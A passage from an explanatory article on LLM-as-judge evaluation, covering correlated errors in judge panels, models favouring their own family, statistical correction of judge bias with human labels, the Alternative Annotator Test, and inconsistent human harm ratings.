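On RewardBench and the other two sets of problems, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A developer needs correct labels to identify the best judge, but also needs them to weight the votes by each judge's accuracy, which hardly helped. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

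By the same calculation, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the language problems. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer was whatever most of the crowd said. A model that avoided a mistake most people make would be marked wrong.

### Choosing different judges

Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, each of the three most similar pairs of judges included models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

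More accurate models may be more alike in the errors they still make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three judges together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts, had errors that correlated at about 0.2 and were worth between 3.5 and 4 votes.

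The errors of strong and weak models were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone (93.3%). On 300 comparisons about safety, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel was right more often, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%. These differences are small for so few comparisons, but they fit the idea that variety helps most when no judge is much better than the rest.

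Ignoring the correlation can also make a result look more certain than it is. A developer who asks ten judges 100 questions gets 1,000 votes, but they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 questions and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. On one group of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, but only 52% when they counted each question once. On mathematics questions, the two methods almost always gave the same result.

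Using a different type of judge doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two typed decision models. When the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error; about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Some of these errors may only mean that the models marked more strictly than the human raters. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which cases to pass on. The main benefit was lower cost, since the language models were at least 16 times as expensive.

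The choice of judges can also favour a particular family of models. *Who Judges Matters* had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge answers from all four families, though no judge saw its own answers. The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected the quality of the answers, not favouritism. By that measure, Qwen, which wrote the best answers, looked heavily biased, and Yi, which wrote the weakest, looked neutral.

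The study therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. With ties counted as half a win, Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model judged them and 42.1% when models from the other families did. All four families did better under their own judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce this advantage, but adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced it by 61%, so judges may partly be favouring familiar wording.

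Switching from a panel that represented all four model families equally to one with a different mix changed the result of 18.5% of comparisons. A balanced panel treats those four families alike, but a model from a fifth family would still have no judge from its own family. The study used older open models, so the advantage of sharing a family with a judge may be smaller or larger in current ones.

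### Correcting a judge with human labels

A panel can't remove a bias that its members share, but a developer can estimate that bias by having people label some of the same cases. Suppose a judge prefers a new model's answers in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500, labeled by both people and the judge, the judge prefers the new model 61% of the time and people prefer it 57% of the time. The judge's rate is 4 points too high, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 comparisons is 56%.

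The correction saves more human labels when the judge and the people disagree less often. If they disagree on 15% of the 500 comparisons, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 760 comparisons to get the same precision. If they disagree on 25%, the corrected figure is slightly less precise than the human labels alone, even with the judge's 10,000 verdicts. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, corrections of this kind can save at most half the human labels.

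Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. A model in training has a loss, a number that measures how badly it fits the preference labels. The judge labels a large set of answer pairs, and both people and the judge label a small one. The training program then minimises

corrected loss = loss on the large set − (loss on the small set with the judge's labels − loss on the small set with human labels)

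The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss. If the judge favours long answers, the large set rewards the model for writing them, and the correction removes that reward.

Because the two sets may contain different kinds of answers, the method gives more weight to the pairs in the small set that resemble those in the large one. This only works if the small set contains some examples of every kind of answer in the large set. The method also assumes that both sets use the same kinds of prompts and that the human labels are correct.

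In the experiments, Xia and colleagues gave the judge a known bias in each task and supplied reliable labels for 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of comparison answers.

| Task | Judge's bias | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | Reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Towards the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
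| Summaries | Towards longer ones | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Towards wording it finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap between the uncorrected model and the one trained only on reliable labels. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% even when only 5% of the labels were reliable. A second method, which doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, gave less consistent results.

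A sentiment model supplied the reliable labels for the film reviews in these experiments, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue, so none came directly from people judging the pairs. Haiku also judged the final answers in the summary and dialogue tasks. When GPT-6 Luna judged them instead, the correction still helped with summaries, but the gain in dialogue was within the margin of error. The experiments show that a small labelled sample can pull a model towards the labeller's preferences, but not how well the method corrects the ways a real machine judge differs from people, which may be less regular than a bias that researchers added on purpose.

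A small sample also limits which biases the method can correct. If only 10 of 500 human-labelled pairs are in African American English, that is too few to reliably estimate the judge's bias against that dialect. An average over all 500 would hide that bias, just as Skywork-8B's overall score hid opposite leanings on gender and race.

### Deciding whether a model can replace raters

Instead of correcting a judge, a developer may want to know whether it is good enough to use alone. How often it agrees with people doesn't settle this, because it isn't obvious how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 labelled items.

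Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal rate comments as toxic or not. For each comment, the test checks whether Ann or the model agrees more with Ben and Cal, and both get credit if they tie. If the model does at least as well as Ann on 80% of comments, and Ann does at least as well as the model on 86%, Ann is 6 points ahead.

The model can still beat Ann, because the test gives it an allowance, ε, for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. With an allowance of 15, the model wins if the data show that Ann's true lead is less than 15 points. If Ann led by 6 points in the sample, the model's win would narrowly miss statistical significance with 100 comments but could reach it with 200. The developer repeats the comparison for Ben and Cal, correcting for multiple tests, and may replace the raters if the model beats at least half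 of them.

The researchers tried this with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed. None passed on MT-Bench, although its agreement rates are usually cited to support using models as judges. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Newer models might do better, but the result would still depend on the allowance. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 30 points, and nearly every model failed when it was below 5.

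The test helps decide whether one more rater is worth the money, but it doesn't measure bias. It compares the model with one person at a time, so a model can win just by being less noisy. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer on tasks with fixed categories and the average on numerical ratings. If three examiners all mark second-language writers 5 points too low, a model that does the same will score better than one that marks them fairly.

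A model can even pass without telling good work from bad. Experts rating the factual consistency of summaries gave 89% of them the top mark. The only model that passed, a small one from Mistral, gave the top mark about as often, but across all its ratings of the summaries, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. The researchers suggest giving rare marks more weight in such cases.

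### When human labels are unstable

Correcting a judge and testing it against raters both treat human labels as the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that the labels are reliable enough for this. When they filtered out inconsistent raters, nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts on harm changed. One person in their data rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm, and gave a reworded version of the request 0. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

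The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, so adding more raters won't average out their effect. If developers corrected a judge to match all the raters, it could become too lenient but still look accurate because it agreed closely with people. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

Some of the 13 points may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent group would tend to include people who give high ratings even if inconsistency had no effect on leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the models trained on their labels.

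The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues' objection is that developers can find out which labels are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. Having raters label even a small share of items twice would help identify such cases, which developers could use to correct or test a judge. Developers can also detect many biases without human labels. A judge that changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped is biased or noisy, whatever people think of the answers. The objection is much stronger for questions such as how harmful a borderline request is, where agreement with unstable labels is weak evidence that a judge is right.

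Labelling items twice won't reveal a prejudice that raters hold consistently. Researchers can look for one by changing a single feature of an item, as they do with machines, but they usually have to show each version to different people. Sap and colleagues, for example, told only some raters which dialect a tweet was in. Needing more raters makes this test more expensive for people than for machines.
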